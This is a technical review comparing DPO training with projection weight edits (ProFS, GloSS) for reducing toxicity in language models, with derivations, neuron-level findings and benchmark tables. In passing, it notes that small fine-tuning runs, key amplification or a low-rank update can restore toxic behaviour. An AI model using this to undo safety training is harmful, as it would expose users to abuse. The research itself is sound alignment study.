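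## Whether a projection edit approximates DPO

Uppaal and colleagues claim that ProFS is a denoised version of a single DPO step. They assume a linear logistic model of the next token and a factor model of the hidden states, consider the gradient only at the first training step, and treat the SVD as a better way of finding toxic directions than averaging. Their argument gives some reason to expect the two methods to act on overlapping directions. It does not show that the methods change the weights in the same way, and research on what DPO does inside models suggests that they do not.

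### The derivation

In the logistic model, a hidden state x passes through a single weight matrix W. The score of a token y is the dot product of the result with the token's output vector o_y:

π(y | x) = exp(o_y · Wx) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary. A real language model ends with a calculation of this kind, but the logistic model leaves out the nine layers of attention and feed-forward blocks between the value matrix at layer 15 of GPT-2 medium and the output.

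At the start of training every margin is 0, so all pairs have the same weight. Write x⁺ and o⁺ for the toxic text's hidden state and the output vector of its next token, and x⁻ and o⁻ for those of its non-toxic partner. The gradient that Uppaal and colleagues derive is

∇L = −(β/N) · Σ [o⁺(x⁺)ᵀ − o⁻(x⁻)ᵀ], summed over the N pairs

(The initial weight of 0.5 should make the constant β/2N, but this affects only the size of the step.)

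They then replace x⁺ and x⁻ with their parts in the factor model, where μ is the common-word direction, B holds the toxic directions and C the context directions. The bracket for one pair becomes

(a⁺o⁺ − a⁻o⁻)μᵀ + o⁺fᵀBᵀ + (o⁺ − o⁻)gᵀCᵀ + noise

The second term contains B, so a DPO step includes information about the toxic directions, mixed with common words, context and noise. Uppaal and colleagues infer that a better estimate of B would allow a step with less of the other three, and that the SVD provides such an estimate.

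The context term is the best support for the word "denoised". When ProFS subtracts x⁻ from x⁺, the shared context cancels. It does not cancel in the DPO gradient, because the two texts continue with different tokens. Averaging over many pairs removes the context from the gradient only if a text's subject is unrelated to the difference between those tokens. If the factor model is right, ProFS therefore removes context that the DPO gradient retains.

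As Duan and colleagues interpret it, the factor model assumes that the toxic, context and common-word directions are at right angles to each other, that their amounts vary independently, and that both texts in a pair share the same context. Independence is doubtful for toxicity because sexual insults, for example, tend to occur in text about sex. Their layer-by-layer test gave mixed results in both GPT-2 medium, where it found swearwords mainly in the middle layers, and Qwen3 0.6B. In Qwen3, the directions at layers 21 and 22 promoted swearwords, but the direction at layer 12 promoted fragments such as "ratified" and "municip", and the one at layer 27 promoted "Conference" and "Broadcasting". These results are evidence against the factor model at some layers, but weaker evidence than they seem, because formal words could be at the opposite end of an axis from swearing.

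### Input side and output side

The gradient is a sum of matrices of the form oxᵀ. Adding such a matrix to W changes the output for an input h by o(x · h), so x determines which inputs the change affects, and o determines the direction in which their outputs change.

In the derivation, the toxic directions come from the hidden states that enter W. Removing them from the input would give W(I − P), whose output no longer depends on the toxic part. ProFS instead computes (I − P)W, which removes the toxic subspace from the matrix's output. The appendix moves from the gradient to this edit without explaining why the projection changes from the input side to the output side.

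The gap matters more in a real model. The value matrix in GPT-2 medium has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, and it takes 4,096 neuron coefficients as input. The toxic subspace lies in the 1,024-dimensional hidden-state space, so a developer can only remove it from the matrix's output.

The treatment of Z(x) causes a related difficulty. The gradient of log Z(x) is ō(x)xᵀ, where ō(x) is the average output vector, weighted by the predicted probability of each token. According to the appendix, these terms cancel when one text's gradient is subtracted from the other's. That is true only if both texts have the same hidden state, as they do at the first token of two responses to one prompt. But then x⁺ and x⁻ are the same vector x, and the pair contributes

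(o⁺ − o⁻)xᵀ

At the first token the contexts are the same, so the hidden states do not differ and no toxic factor can be extracted from them. At later tokens the contexts differ and the toxic factor returns, but Z(x) no longer cancels.

The simple case suggests a better argument than the published one. The difference o⁺ − o⁻, which might be the output vector of a swearword minus that of "work", is on the output side, where ProFS acts. The first two ProFS directions at layer 14 of GPT-2 medium have large dot products with the output vectors of swearwords, so a DPO step that makes the same words less likely should have a component along these directions. The argument is most convincing for the last layers, because little processing remains between the block and the output vectors.

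### The measured overlap

Uppaal and colleagues tested the output side directly. They calculated the real DPO gradient G for the value matrix at each layer of GPT-2 medium, at the first training step, and measured how much of it lies in the toxic subspace:

overlap = ‖PG‖ / ‖G‖

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if every column of G lies in the subspace and 0 if every column is perpendicular to it. For a random matrix, the overlap should be about √(k/D), where k is the number of directions removed and D is the length of the hidden state. With k = 2 and D = 1,024, that is about 0.04.

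They measured the overlap using 8, 32 and 128 pairs, plotted it by layer, and described it as substantial compared with the average of ten random matrices. It was stronger in later layers and increased with the number of pairs, which fits the idea that averaging cancels noise.

An overlap well above 0.04 can still leave most of the gradient outside the subspace. For example, an overlap of 0.3 would mean that only 9% of the squared size of G lies inside it. Random matrices are a weak baseline, because a language model's gradients are rarely spread evenly over all directions, whatever the data. Pairs that differ in length or topic would give a more demanding comparison. Since the gradient and the subspace come from the same kind of data, any accidental difference between the toxic and non-toxic texts could raise the overlap.

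Uppaal and colleagues also compared how the two methods change the probabilities of individual tokens. Starting at layer 11 of GPT-2 medium, they either replaced the weights with the DPO model's or applied ProFS, extending the range one layer at a time. Under both methods, toxic tokens became less likely and frequent tokens more likely, and each added layer strengthened the effect. The combined effect of the layers was close to the sum of their separate effects. ProFS had more of its effect in the later layers. The similarity between the methods is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any method that reduces swearing has to make swearwords less likely.

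### Toxic text in the preferred slot

The appendix to the ProFS paper puts the toxic text in the preferred slot of the DPO loss, so gradient descent on the loss as written would make the model more toxic.

Correcting the order of the texts multiplies the whole gradient by −1. Its span stays the same, just as (3, 1) and (−3, −1) lie on the same line, and so does its overlap with the toxic subspace. The claim about a shared subspace therefore still holds. However, the appendix interprets the step as a noisy elimination of toxic information, and because its order reverses the step's direction, the step would instead strengthen the toxic behaviour.

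The mistake is easy to correct, but it shows a limit of the argument. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses reverses a DPO step but doesn't change the projection.

### What one step leaves out

A plain gradient step with learning rate η replaces W with W − ηG. ProFS replaces it with W − PW. The two are equal only if

ηG = PW

The right-hand side is the original matrix's entire output in the toxic subspace, while the left-hand side depends on the training pairs and the learning rate. Even if G lay entirely inside the subspace, it would not necessarily match PW neuron by neuron, so the step could remove only part of the toxic output or overshoot.

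The optimiser adds another difference. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained their DPO models with RMSprop, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running average of its recent size. At the first step, nearly every weight therefore changes by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. The change to W can then have a different span from G.

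An analysis of the first training step also cannot show where training ends. Lee and colleagues' DPO run on GPT-2 medium converged after about 6,000 pairs. As training proceeds, DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly. The hidden states change too, because every earlier layer is also learning, so the gradient at layer 15 late in training depends on different inputs than it did at the start.

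### Averaging and the SVD

The last premise is that the SVD needs less data than DPO because it extracts the toxic subspace directly, whereas DPO averages over pairs. Whether the SVD is the better estimator depends on how toxicity varies between texts.

If every toxic text expressed a single direction by the same amount, averaging the differences would recover that direction slightly better than the SVD. Suppose there are 500 pairs and 1,024 dimensions, and the toxic part of each difference is twice as large as the typical noise in one coordinate. Standard results for large noisy matrices then give a cosine similarity with the true direction of about 0.81 for the average and 0.76 for the SVD. Averaging does better because it makes use of the differences all pointing the same way, and the SVD does not.

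The SVD works better than averaging when there are several toxic directions. If half the pairs differ by (2, 0) because of swearing and half by (0, 2) because of insults, the average is (1, 1), which mixes the two directions. An SVD that keeps two directions recovers the whole plane. It is also less affected by flipped labels, which make the average smaller.

Unlike this simple average, the DPO gradient is a matrix that records which neurons were active when each output should have changed, so swearing and insults can remain separate if they involve different neurons. A literal denoised DPO step would apply the SVD to G, keep its largest components and subtract them from W, scaled by the learning rate. This would preserve the sign of the preference, which ProFS discards.

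### The toxic vectors that remain after DPO

Lee and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how DPO reduces toxicity inside a model. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of toxic and non-toxic comments, then searched GPT-2 medium for value vectors that pointed in the classifier's toxic direction. One of these vectors, at layer 19, promotes swearwords as well as "garbage" and "trash".

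DPO reduced the model's toxicity score from 45.3% to 20.8%, yet the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Throughout the model, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The toxic vectors' coefficients fell because the hidden states had shifted away from the corresponding neurons' keys, which made those neurons fire less strongly. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic vectors rather than removing them.

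The shift comes from many tiny changes in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors there moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they can still add to it because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons small negative coefficients. If a value vector changes by −0.001 along some direction and its coefficient is −0.05, its output changes by +0.00005, so three thousand such neurons together contribute 0.15.

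A high cosine similarity does not by itself distinguish DPO from a projection edit. Removing two random directions from a 1,024-dimensional vector typically leaves a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original. The two methods differ in that a projection edit changes the vectors with large toxic components most, whereas DPO left those vectors almost unchanged.

To test their account, Lee and colleagues multiplied by ten the keys for the seven value vectors most aligned with the toxic direction. The DPO model's toxicity rose to 45.8%, about the level before DPO training, and its perplexity did not get worse. This confirms that the vectors can still produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence that DPO works mainly by bypassing them, because amplifying such vectors can also raise toxicity in a model without DPO. When Duan and colleagues multiplied the positive coefficients of toxic vectors by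 ten in a Qwen3 base model, its toxicity also rose rapidly.

### Small shifts across all neurons

Yang and colleagues measured how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. They trained GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B with DPO on the same toxicity pairs that Lee and colleagues used. They then used activation patching to isolate the effect of the 256 most toxic neurons, setting those neurons' coefficients in each original model to their average values after DPO and leaving everything else unchanged.

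Patching these neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The earlier account therefore explains some of the effect but not most of it, even in GPT-2 medium, the model for which Lee and colleagues developed it.

The value vectors again kept a cosine similarity of 0.99, while the coefficients shifted slightly in every layer. Between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less in the toxic direction after DPO, and the rest wrote more. These opposing changes partly cancel, leaving an overall reduction. Both teams suggest that a KL penalty keeps the weight changes small. Yang and colleagues had added one to the DPO loss, so their results may not apply fully to ordinary DPO.

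The neurons that reduced toxicity fall into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its coefficient was positive or negative before DPO.

| Value vector points | Coefficient before DPO | Change in coefficient | Effect on the hidden state | Share, GPT-2 medium | Share, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | Less toxic output | 6.9% | 25.4% |
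| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further | More output against toxicity | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | More output against toxicity | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | Less toxic output | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Yang and colleagues say that the two groups with value vectors pointing away from toxicity promote "anti-toxicity". This description is less accurate when the coefficient is negative, because a vector that points away from toxicity then adds toxicity, and raising the coefficient towards zero only removes that contribution. The neurons that push more strongly against toxicity are in the middle two rows, and they make up between 40% and 49% of the toxicity-reducing neurons in the four models.

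The changes in the third column follow from how the groups were chosen. If a value vector stays the same and points towards toxicity, its neuron can write less toxicity only if its coefficient falls. Patching all four groups at once is more informative. It lowered toxicity further than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral, and slightly less than DPO did in Llama and Gemma. Patching the neurons that had moved the other way raised toxicity in all four models. The small shifts therefore affect what the models write, but the four-group patch differs from DPO because it leaves out every opposing change.

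DPO seems to produce a large number of nearly random changes to individual neurons, with a small average bias. The correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the toxic direction was at most 0.004. For GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues also replaced the single toxic direction with three, which represented swearing, mild insults and sexual terms. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons wrote less along at least one of these directions and more along another. The figure would be 75% if increases and decreases were equally likely and independent across the three directions.

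### An edit that imitates DPO

Yang and colleagues used these results to build an activation edit that needs no DPO training. It multiplies a neuron's coefficient by 0.99 if the neuron added toxicity and by 1.01 if it reduced it. The main version edits the 55% of neurons in each group most closely aligned with the toxic direction.

A 1% change can have a large effect because the contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the neurons that add toxicity contribute +100 and the others −98, leaving +2. After the edit, the totals are +99 and −98.98, leaving +0.02.

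| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.5% | 49.6% | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 46.5% | 48.8% | 48.2% | 45.5% |
| Four groups patched | 13.9% | 27.8% | 26.0% | 13.8% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 19.1% |
| Activation edit | 20.3% | 24.1% | 21.6% | 12.5% |

The edit matched DPO's toxicity on Llama and had lower toxicity on the other three models, with lower perplexity on all four. But its continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text. On Llama, for example, the F1 score for this overlap was 0.225 in the original model, 0.221 after DPO and 0.196 after the edit. Whether the edit outperforms DPO therefore depends on which measure of language quality one uses.

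A version without a classifier finds the toxic direction by averaging the embeddings of five swearwords and insults, then subtracting the average embedding of five words such as "hello" and "friend". Editing 60% of neurons this way left Gemma and Mistral less toxic than DPO did, but left GPT-2 medium and Llama more toxic.

The edit changes coefficients while the model runs, so it counts as activation steering. But if each neuron's group is fixed in advance, a developer could store the same change in the weights by making each neuron's value vector 1% longer or shorter. This weight edit would arguably approximate DPO better than ProFS does, at least for toxicity, because it spreads small changes over many neurons and, unlike a projection, depends on which end of the axis is toxic.

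### Reversing a tendency and deleting an axis

The earlier example of a three-neuron block shows how the two kinds of change differ. The toxic components of its value vectors were 2, −1 and 0, and its neuron coefficients were 1, 0.5 and 1, so its toxic output was 1.5. The projection edit lowered this to zero.

Suppose instead that a DPO step has to make a toxic token less likely in this context. The step reduces each neuron's toxic component in proportion to its coefficient. With a step size of 1, much larger than in real training, the components become 1, −1.5 and −1. The block now writes

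1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) + 1 × (−1) = −0.75

The first neuron used to add toxicity and now opposes it. The second already opposed toxicity and now does so more strongly, and the third has started to oppose it.

This ability matters when toxicity comes from elsewhere in the model. If attention or an earlier layer has added 0.75 units along the toxic direction to the hidden state, the block after the DPO step cancels them, but the projected block cannot. A projection along Yang and colleagues' toxic direction removes the contributions of all four of their neuron groups to that direction, including the groups that DPO strengthens.

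Deletion has the advantage of being more predictable than DPO, because a projected block writes nothing in the deleted subspace, whatever the prompt. After DPO, the result depends on a balance between many opposing contributions, and an unusual prompt may upset that balance.

### Later fine-tuning

The studies discussed here do not establish whether a deleted behaviour stays away longer than a bypassed one. Lee and colleagues ask whether eliminating toxic regions would make alignment more robust, but they leave the question to future work. They cite studies in which as few as 100 fine-tuning examples undid a model's alignment. These results are a reason to doubt that alignment by training lasts, but they do not compare it with weight edits. Neither Uppaal and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report fine-tuning their models again after the intervention, so their toxicity scores do not measure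 durability.

The experiment in which Lee and colleagues amplified seven keys comes closest to testing the effect of further training, but it changed the weights deliberately instead. A projection edit would block that change only in the layers it covers, so the protection would be incomplete in GPT-2 medium. Of the seven toxic value vectors that Lee and colleagues list as examples, three are in layers 12 and 13, but ProFS got its lowest toxicity score by editing layers 15 to 24.

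A projection edit does not constrain later training, so fine-tuning can still change the value vectors. If the new data reward toxic text, fine-tuning can restore the deleted directions. The deleted part of each matrix, PW, has a rank of at most 2 in GPT-2 medium and 10 in the larger models, so a LoRA update of rank 64 has enough rank to restore all of it. Experiments would be needed to measure how quickly this happens and whether it takes more data than undoing DPO. A fair test would start with a DPO model and an edited model of equal toxicity, fine-tune both on the same text, and track their toxicity during training. It should include harmless text as well as abusive text, since developers often fine-tune a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

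## DPO and weight editing compared

If the SVD finds toxic directions more efficiently than DPO does, ProFS should need fewer preference pairs and tolerate more wrong labels. Uppaal and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2 medium, and Duan and colleagues later ran DPO, ProFS and GloSS on six larger models. When DPO has at most 2,000 pairs, the edits usually lower toxicity more than DPO does, but they also reduce fluency more. With far more data, DPO has lowered toxicity more than either edit, although under different conditions.

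### The effect of dataset size

Uppaal and colleagues gave both methods the same number of randomly chosen toxicity pairs and averaged three runs. They ran DPO with β = 0.1 and the default settings in Lee and colleagues' code, and stopped each run once the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved.

| Pairs | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS | Perplexity, DPO | Perplexity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
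| None | 48.0% | 48.0% | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 47.9% | 40.7% | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| 50 | 47.4% | 30.6% | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| 100 | 46.1% | 28.6% | 29.7 | 32.4 |
| 500 | 37.6% | 26.8% | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 37.6% | 26.6% | 29.8 | 32.3 |

With 50 pairs, ProFS achieves most of its effect, while DPO hardly changes the model. Results from smaller samples are unreliable. With ten pairs, the edited model's toxicity was 42.6%, higher than with five, and the standard deviation over the three runs was almost seven percentage points.

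Neither method gained much from more than 500 pairs. This is unsurprising for ProFS, because the SVD only has to find a few directions. It is more surprising for DPO, which did no better with 1,000 pairs than with 500 and only slightly better with 2,000 (36.4%). This suggests that DPO was not limited by a lack of data. The stopping rule may have limited it instead, since it is based on the loss on preference pairs, which did not predict how well a model wrote in the experiments on Reddit summaries.

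### Flipped labels

For the noise test, Uppaal and colleagues kept the dataset at 500 pairs and reversed some labels at random. The last column below gives 1 − 2ε, the share of the signal that remains in the first DPO step when a share ε of the labels is wrong.

| Labels flipped | Toxicity, ProFS | Toxicity, DPO | Share of DPO's reduction that remains | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.8% | 37.6% | 100% | 100% |
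| 10% | 26.5% | 42.1% | 57% | 80% |
| 20% | 26.7% | 44.6% | 33% | 60% |
| 30% | 26.8% | 45.8% | 21% | 40% |
| 40% | 27.3% | 48.0% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 28.2% | 51.4% | None (toxicity rose) | 0% |

DPO lost its effect faster than the first-step calculation predicts. With half the labels flipped, toxicity should have stayed near 48%, but it rose by 3.4 points, well outside the variation between runs. A possible reason is that DPO memorises individual pairs in later steps, and half the pairs in that run favoured the toxic text. ProFS changed little at any noise level, because the SVD does not depend on which text in a pair is preferred.

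The comparison covers only plain DPO, because neither Uppaal and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues include a noise-robust loss such as rDPO or Dr. DPO among their baselines. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO did as well as DPO on clean labels, so it might recover much of what DPO lost here. A perfect correction would still only return DPO to 37.6%, well above ProFS. With 50% of labels flipped, no correction is possible, and rDPO's formula divides by zero.

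Randomly flipped preference labels are also an easy kind of noise for ProFS, because each pair still contains the same two texts. Pairs whose texts differ mainly in length or topic would be a harder test.

A wider comparison on GPT-2 medium covered three more methods. KTO, which trains on single responses labelled good or bad, lowered toxicity only to 41.1%. DExperts, which combines the model's predictions with those of a toxic and a non-toxic model, reached 13.9%, but its text was clearly less fluent. Toxification Reversal, which steers the attention heads while the model runs, reached 27.9%, close to ProFS's score, but has to run the model twice. For the noise test, Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic models in DExperts, which raised toxicity to 88%, and the positive and negative prompts in Toxification Reversal, which raised it to 54.9%. These swaps were complete reversals,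 whereas only half the labels for DPO and ProFS were wrong, so the noise scores are not directly comparable.

### Fluency, question answering and cost

ProFS raised GPT-2 medium's perplexity on Wikipedia text by 9%, while DPO barely changed it. When the larger GPT-2 XL scored text written by each model, perplexity was 18.5 for the unedited model and 19.0 for both the ProFS and DPO models. The ProFS edit therefore made the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text but did not make its own continuations look much less natural.

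The milder edit of layers 10–20 avoids most of the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, and its toxicity of 32.0% is still lower than the DPO model's.

For the larger models, Uppaal and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven question-answering and reasoning tests. The published averages for Mistral 7B are 64.2% before any change, 65.3% after DPO and 63.6% after ProFS. The DPO and ProFS figures do not match the individual test scores, which average 64.6% and 63.2%. Based on those scores, ProFS lowered accuracy by about one point and DPO raised it by about 0.4 points. On a fine-tuned Mistral, OPT 6.7B and GPT-J, accuracy after either method was within 0.6 points of the original.

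Some individual benchmark scores changed more than these averages did. After ProFS, all four models did worse on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, by 0.6 to 2.0 points. All four did better on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short text, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Mistral also lost three points on WinoGrande. None of these changes is severe, but a change in the same direction on all four models is unlikely to be pure chance.

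With 500 pairs and GPT-2 medium, DPO took 187 seconds on one graphics card and ProFS took 16. They used almost the same GPU memory, 10.0 and 9.6 gigabytes, but ProFS used about twice as much ordinary memory. Saving three minutes hardly matters at this size, but the difference would matter more for a model with billions of weights, because DPO repeatedly computes gradients while ProFS only reads the hidden states once. The timings exclude the search for good settings, which can easily take longer than either method. ProFS requires testing several layer ranges and numbers of directions, and DPO requires testing several checkpoints and values of β.

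### Six larger models

Duan and colleagues trained DPO on 2,000 pairs and used 500 for ProFS and GloSS. Their short prompts were the ones from *RealToxicityPrompts* used in the earlier comparison of ProFS with GloSS. Their long prompts were about 1,500 English texts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual collection, chosen because they were likely to produce toxic continuations.

| Model | Short prompts, DPO | Short prompts, ProFS | Short prompts, GloSS | Long prompts, DPO | Long prompts, ProFS | Long prompts, GloSS |
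|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36.8% | 27.7% | 26.2% | 30.6% | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 39.2% | 31.7% | 25.3% | 37.6% | 38.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.2% | 22.7% | 21.4% | 37.2% | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-J 6B | 36.7% | 37.4% | 28.3% | 35.4% | 32.7% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5% | 29.6% | 24.5% | 29.3% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.1% | 23.1% | 22.8% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 21.5% |

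GloSS beat DPO on every model with both prompt sets. ProFS beat DPO on four of the six models with the short prompts, and on a different set of four with the long ones. The ProFS result is more neutral, because the researchers had developed GloSS and had no obvious interest in whether ProFS or DPO came second. It supports the finding on GPT-2 medium, although ProFS did not beat DPO on every model.

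The loss of fluency also recurred. ProFS raised perplexity by 1.1 to 3.0 on these models and GloSS by 0.5 to 2.2. DPO raised it by at most 1.0, and lowered it on Gemma. A second measure, the variety of word sequences in the output, falls when a model repeats itself. On Llama, it was 5.44 for the unedited model, 5.28 after DPO, 5.17 after GloSS and 4.24 after ProFS, so the ProFS model repeated itself much more. ProFS scored lower than DPO on this measure on all six models.

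Editing these models took more pairs than editing GPT-2 medium. With 50 pairs, GloSS lowered toxicity on the short prompts by two to six percentage points, whereas ProFS had lowered GPT-2 medium's by 17. With 200 pairs, GloSS lowered it to 22.1% on Qwen3 14B, 26.0% on Gemma and 27.9% on Llama. These scores are about the same as DPO's with 2,000 pairs on Llama, and lower than DPO's on the other two. Editing a modern model can therefore take far less data than DPO, but a few dozen pairs are not enough.

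Self-Examination, a simple safeguard, did about as well as GloSS. The model checks its own output, tries again up to three times if the output seems harmful, and refuses if the last attempt still does. Toxicity was 24.3% on Qwen3 8B and 24.8% on Llama. The method doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't worsen perplexity. However, it takes extra computation for every response, and anyone who has the model's weights can leave it out.

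### DPO with more data

The DPO baselines in both comparisons are probably weak. Lee and colleagues' run on GPT-2 medium converged only after about 6,000 pairs, three times the largest dataset in these tests. Yang and colleagues trained on all 24,576 pairs. The table shows each study's relative reduction in toxicity, which is the fall divided by the original score.

| Study | Model | Method | Pairs | Before | After | Reduction |
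|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | DPO | 500 | 48.0% | 37.6% | 22% |
| Uppaal and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | DPO | 2,000 | 48.0% | 36.4% | 24% |
| Uppaal and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | ProFS | 500 | 48.0% | 26.8% | 44% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | DPO | About 6,000 | 45.3% | 20.8% | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | DPO | 24,576 | 54.5% | 21.0% | 61% |
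| Duan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 2,000 | 42.7% | 27.5% | 36% |
| Duan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | ProFS | 500 | 42.7% | 29.6% | 31% |
| Duan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GloSS | 500 | 42.7% | 24.5% | 43% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 24,576 | 49.6% | 24.1% | 51% |

On both models, DPO with the full dataset achieved a larger reduction than either edit, but the set-ups differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive. The unedited models' scores differ between studies, even where two teams used the same prompts and classifier. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues generated 20 tokens per prompt while Duan and colleagues scored ten, and a model has less opportunity to write something toxic in a shorter text. Lee and colleagues used a different classifier, and Yang and colleagues added a KL penalty to the DPO loss. Dividing by the original score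 corrects for a constant difference in scale between two studies, but not for these other differences.

The missing experiment would run DPO and the edits on the same 24,576 pairs and score all the models the same way. More data would probably not help ProFS on GPT-2 medium, because toxicity fell by only 0.2 points between 500 and 1,000 pairs. The ranking of the two methods may therefore reverse somewhere above 2,000 pairs.

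The edits also received more tuning than DPO in these comparisons. The 26.8% for ProFS comes from the best of the five layer ranges that Uppaal and colleagues report, while DPO ran with default settings. Duan and colleagues likewise tuned the edits for each model and left DPO at its defaults. Uneven tuning also affected early comparisons of DPO with PPO, where better settings for PPO reversed some of the results.

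A method that works with 500 pairs saves a lot of money when people have to compare responses. It saves little in the case of the toxicity pairs, because software generated them and a developer could have 24,576 for little more than the price of 500.

### What the toxicity score misses

All of these toxicity scores come from a classifier applied to a few words of text, and they don't measure the quality of a continuation. After the GloSS edit, Qwen3 8B continued one prompt by repeating that it was not interested in "your business" until it reached the length limit. Detoxify scored this continuation 0.012 for toxicity, compared with 0.963 for the unedited model's.

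Reports of abuse also get high toxicity scores. One of Duan and colleagues' example prompts begins a woman's account of a man putting his hand somewhere. The six unedited models mostly continued it as a news report of a sexual assault, and their continuations scored between 0.88 and 0.99. Five of the six edited models wrote that the man was after a wallet, a phone or a purse. This is a success by the toxicity score, but a journalist or lawyer who needs an accurate account would see it as a fault.

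The tests also cover a narrow range of models. The largest has 14 billion weights, and nearly all are base models, which continue text and haven't been trained as assistants. Companies that deploy a chatbot usually start from a model that already refuses to insult people, and the tests give little evidence of how much an edit would improve such a model.

### Win rates on broader preferences

Uppaal and colleagues made one direct comparison beyond toxicity. They applied ProFS and DPO to Mistral 7B with 500 pairs each from HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's HH dataset in which GPT-4 has rewritten the preferred responses. GPT-4o mini then rated the responses of the original model and both modified versions from 1 to 10 for harmlessness, helpfulness and detail. The ProFS version beat the original 78.2% of the time, and the DPO version beat it 74.1% of the time.

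Both methods improved on the base model by this measure, but the difference between them is small. If the two rates came from independent samples, each method would need about 860 prompts for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Base Mistral 7B was also a weak baseline, since it had no training in answering questions. Comparing the two methods directly would have been more informative.

Uppaal and colleagues checked the judge's choices against the labels in the training data and found that they matched in 93.2% of cases. But GPT-4 wrote the preferred response in every pair, so the quality gap was usually large. This result does not establish that the judge is reliable when comparing two responses from variants of the same base model.

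Two examples give reason for doubt. In the first, a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi without permission. The original model warns against it and then starts to list the steps. The edited model replies that the user can't, and repeats the request as a statement. The judge preferred the edited model, which is defensible on safety grounds, although the reply offers no alternative, such as asking the neighbour. In the second, a user wants to steal colleagues' passwords with a fake banking website. The original model gives a confused but harmless explanation of how websites encrypt data. The edited model says that the user can't, then that they can try, then that they will probably succeed, and finally that they will probably get caught. The judge again preferred the edited model, although its answer is repetitive and partly encourages the attempt.

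The results for the 19 kinds of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF use the same judge and opponent but include no DPO model. The edited model's average win rate was 74%. All 19 win rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts for each kind. The standard error would then be six to seven percentage points, so the edit's effect on mental manipulation, where the win rate was 56%, could be zero. For most of the other kinds, the edit clearly improved responses by the judge's standard.

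### The trade-offs

The table separates results that researchers have measured from conclusions that rest on an argument.

| Aspect | DPO | Projection edit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Needs thousands of pairs for its best toxicity scores | Works with 50 pairs on GPT-2 medium and about 200 on larger models | Measured, but DPO's best scores come from separate studies |
| Flipped labels | Loses its effect by 40% flips | Almost unaffected at 50% | Measured on one small model, with plain DPO only |
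| Misleading pairs | Learns any consistent difference, including length | May remove length or topic instead of toxicity | Argued |
| Computation | 187 seconds | 16 seconds | Measured on GPT-2 medium, without the search for settings |
| Fluency | Small loss or none | Larger loss | Measured on seven models |
| Question answering | Little change | Little change on average, up to three points lost on single tests | Measured on four models |
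| Range of preferences | Can strengthen or weaken a behaviour | Can only remove an axis | Argued, with one small test of broad preferences |
| Behaviour that depends on the request | Can learn it from suitable pairs | Applies the same change to every request | Argued |
| Transparency | Many small changes that are hard to read | A few directions with readable top words | Partly measured |
| Reversibility | Exact with a saved copy, or with removable LoRA matrices | Exact with a saved copy or the deleted part | Follows from the algebra |

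Uppaal and colleagues present transparency as an advantage of editing, because a developer can inspect the words that each direction promotes before removing it. DPO offers no comparable check. However, a direction with swearwords at the top of its list may also carry something useful further down, and nobody has shown that reading these lists lets people predict the side effects of an edit. Uppaal and colleagues also warn that the method is highly sensitive to the choice of singular vectors.

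The original weights cannot be recovered from the projected weights alone, because many different matrices give the same result after projection. But storing the deleted part takes little space. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, 102,400 numbers are enough to restore the original exactly after removing two directions in each of ten layers. A developer could publish the edited model and keep those numbers private.

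Unintended reversal is a different risk. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO only thinly masks a model's harmful capabilities, so a small disruption almost anywhere in the model could bring them back. They infer this from how small DPO's changes are and do not test it by disrupting a DPO model. Edited models still produce some toxic text, so editing does not completely remove the capability either.

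### Swearing, refusals and helpfulness

Weight editing is most suitable when a developer wants a base model to swear less and has a few hundred preference pairs. Swearing has a recognisable vocabulary, the developer wants only to suppress it, and the direct tests cover this behaviour. GloSS has the better scores on larger models, and its list of bad words suits the task. The developer should start with the middle layers and check ordinary informal writing as well as Wikipedia text. If the developer has tens of thousands of pairs and fluency matters, DPO is the safer choice.

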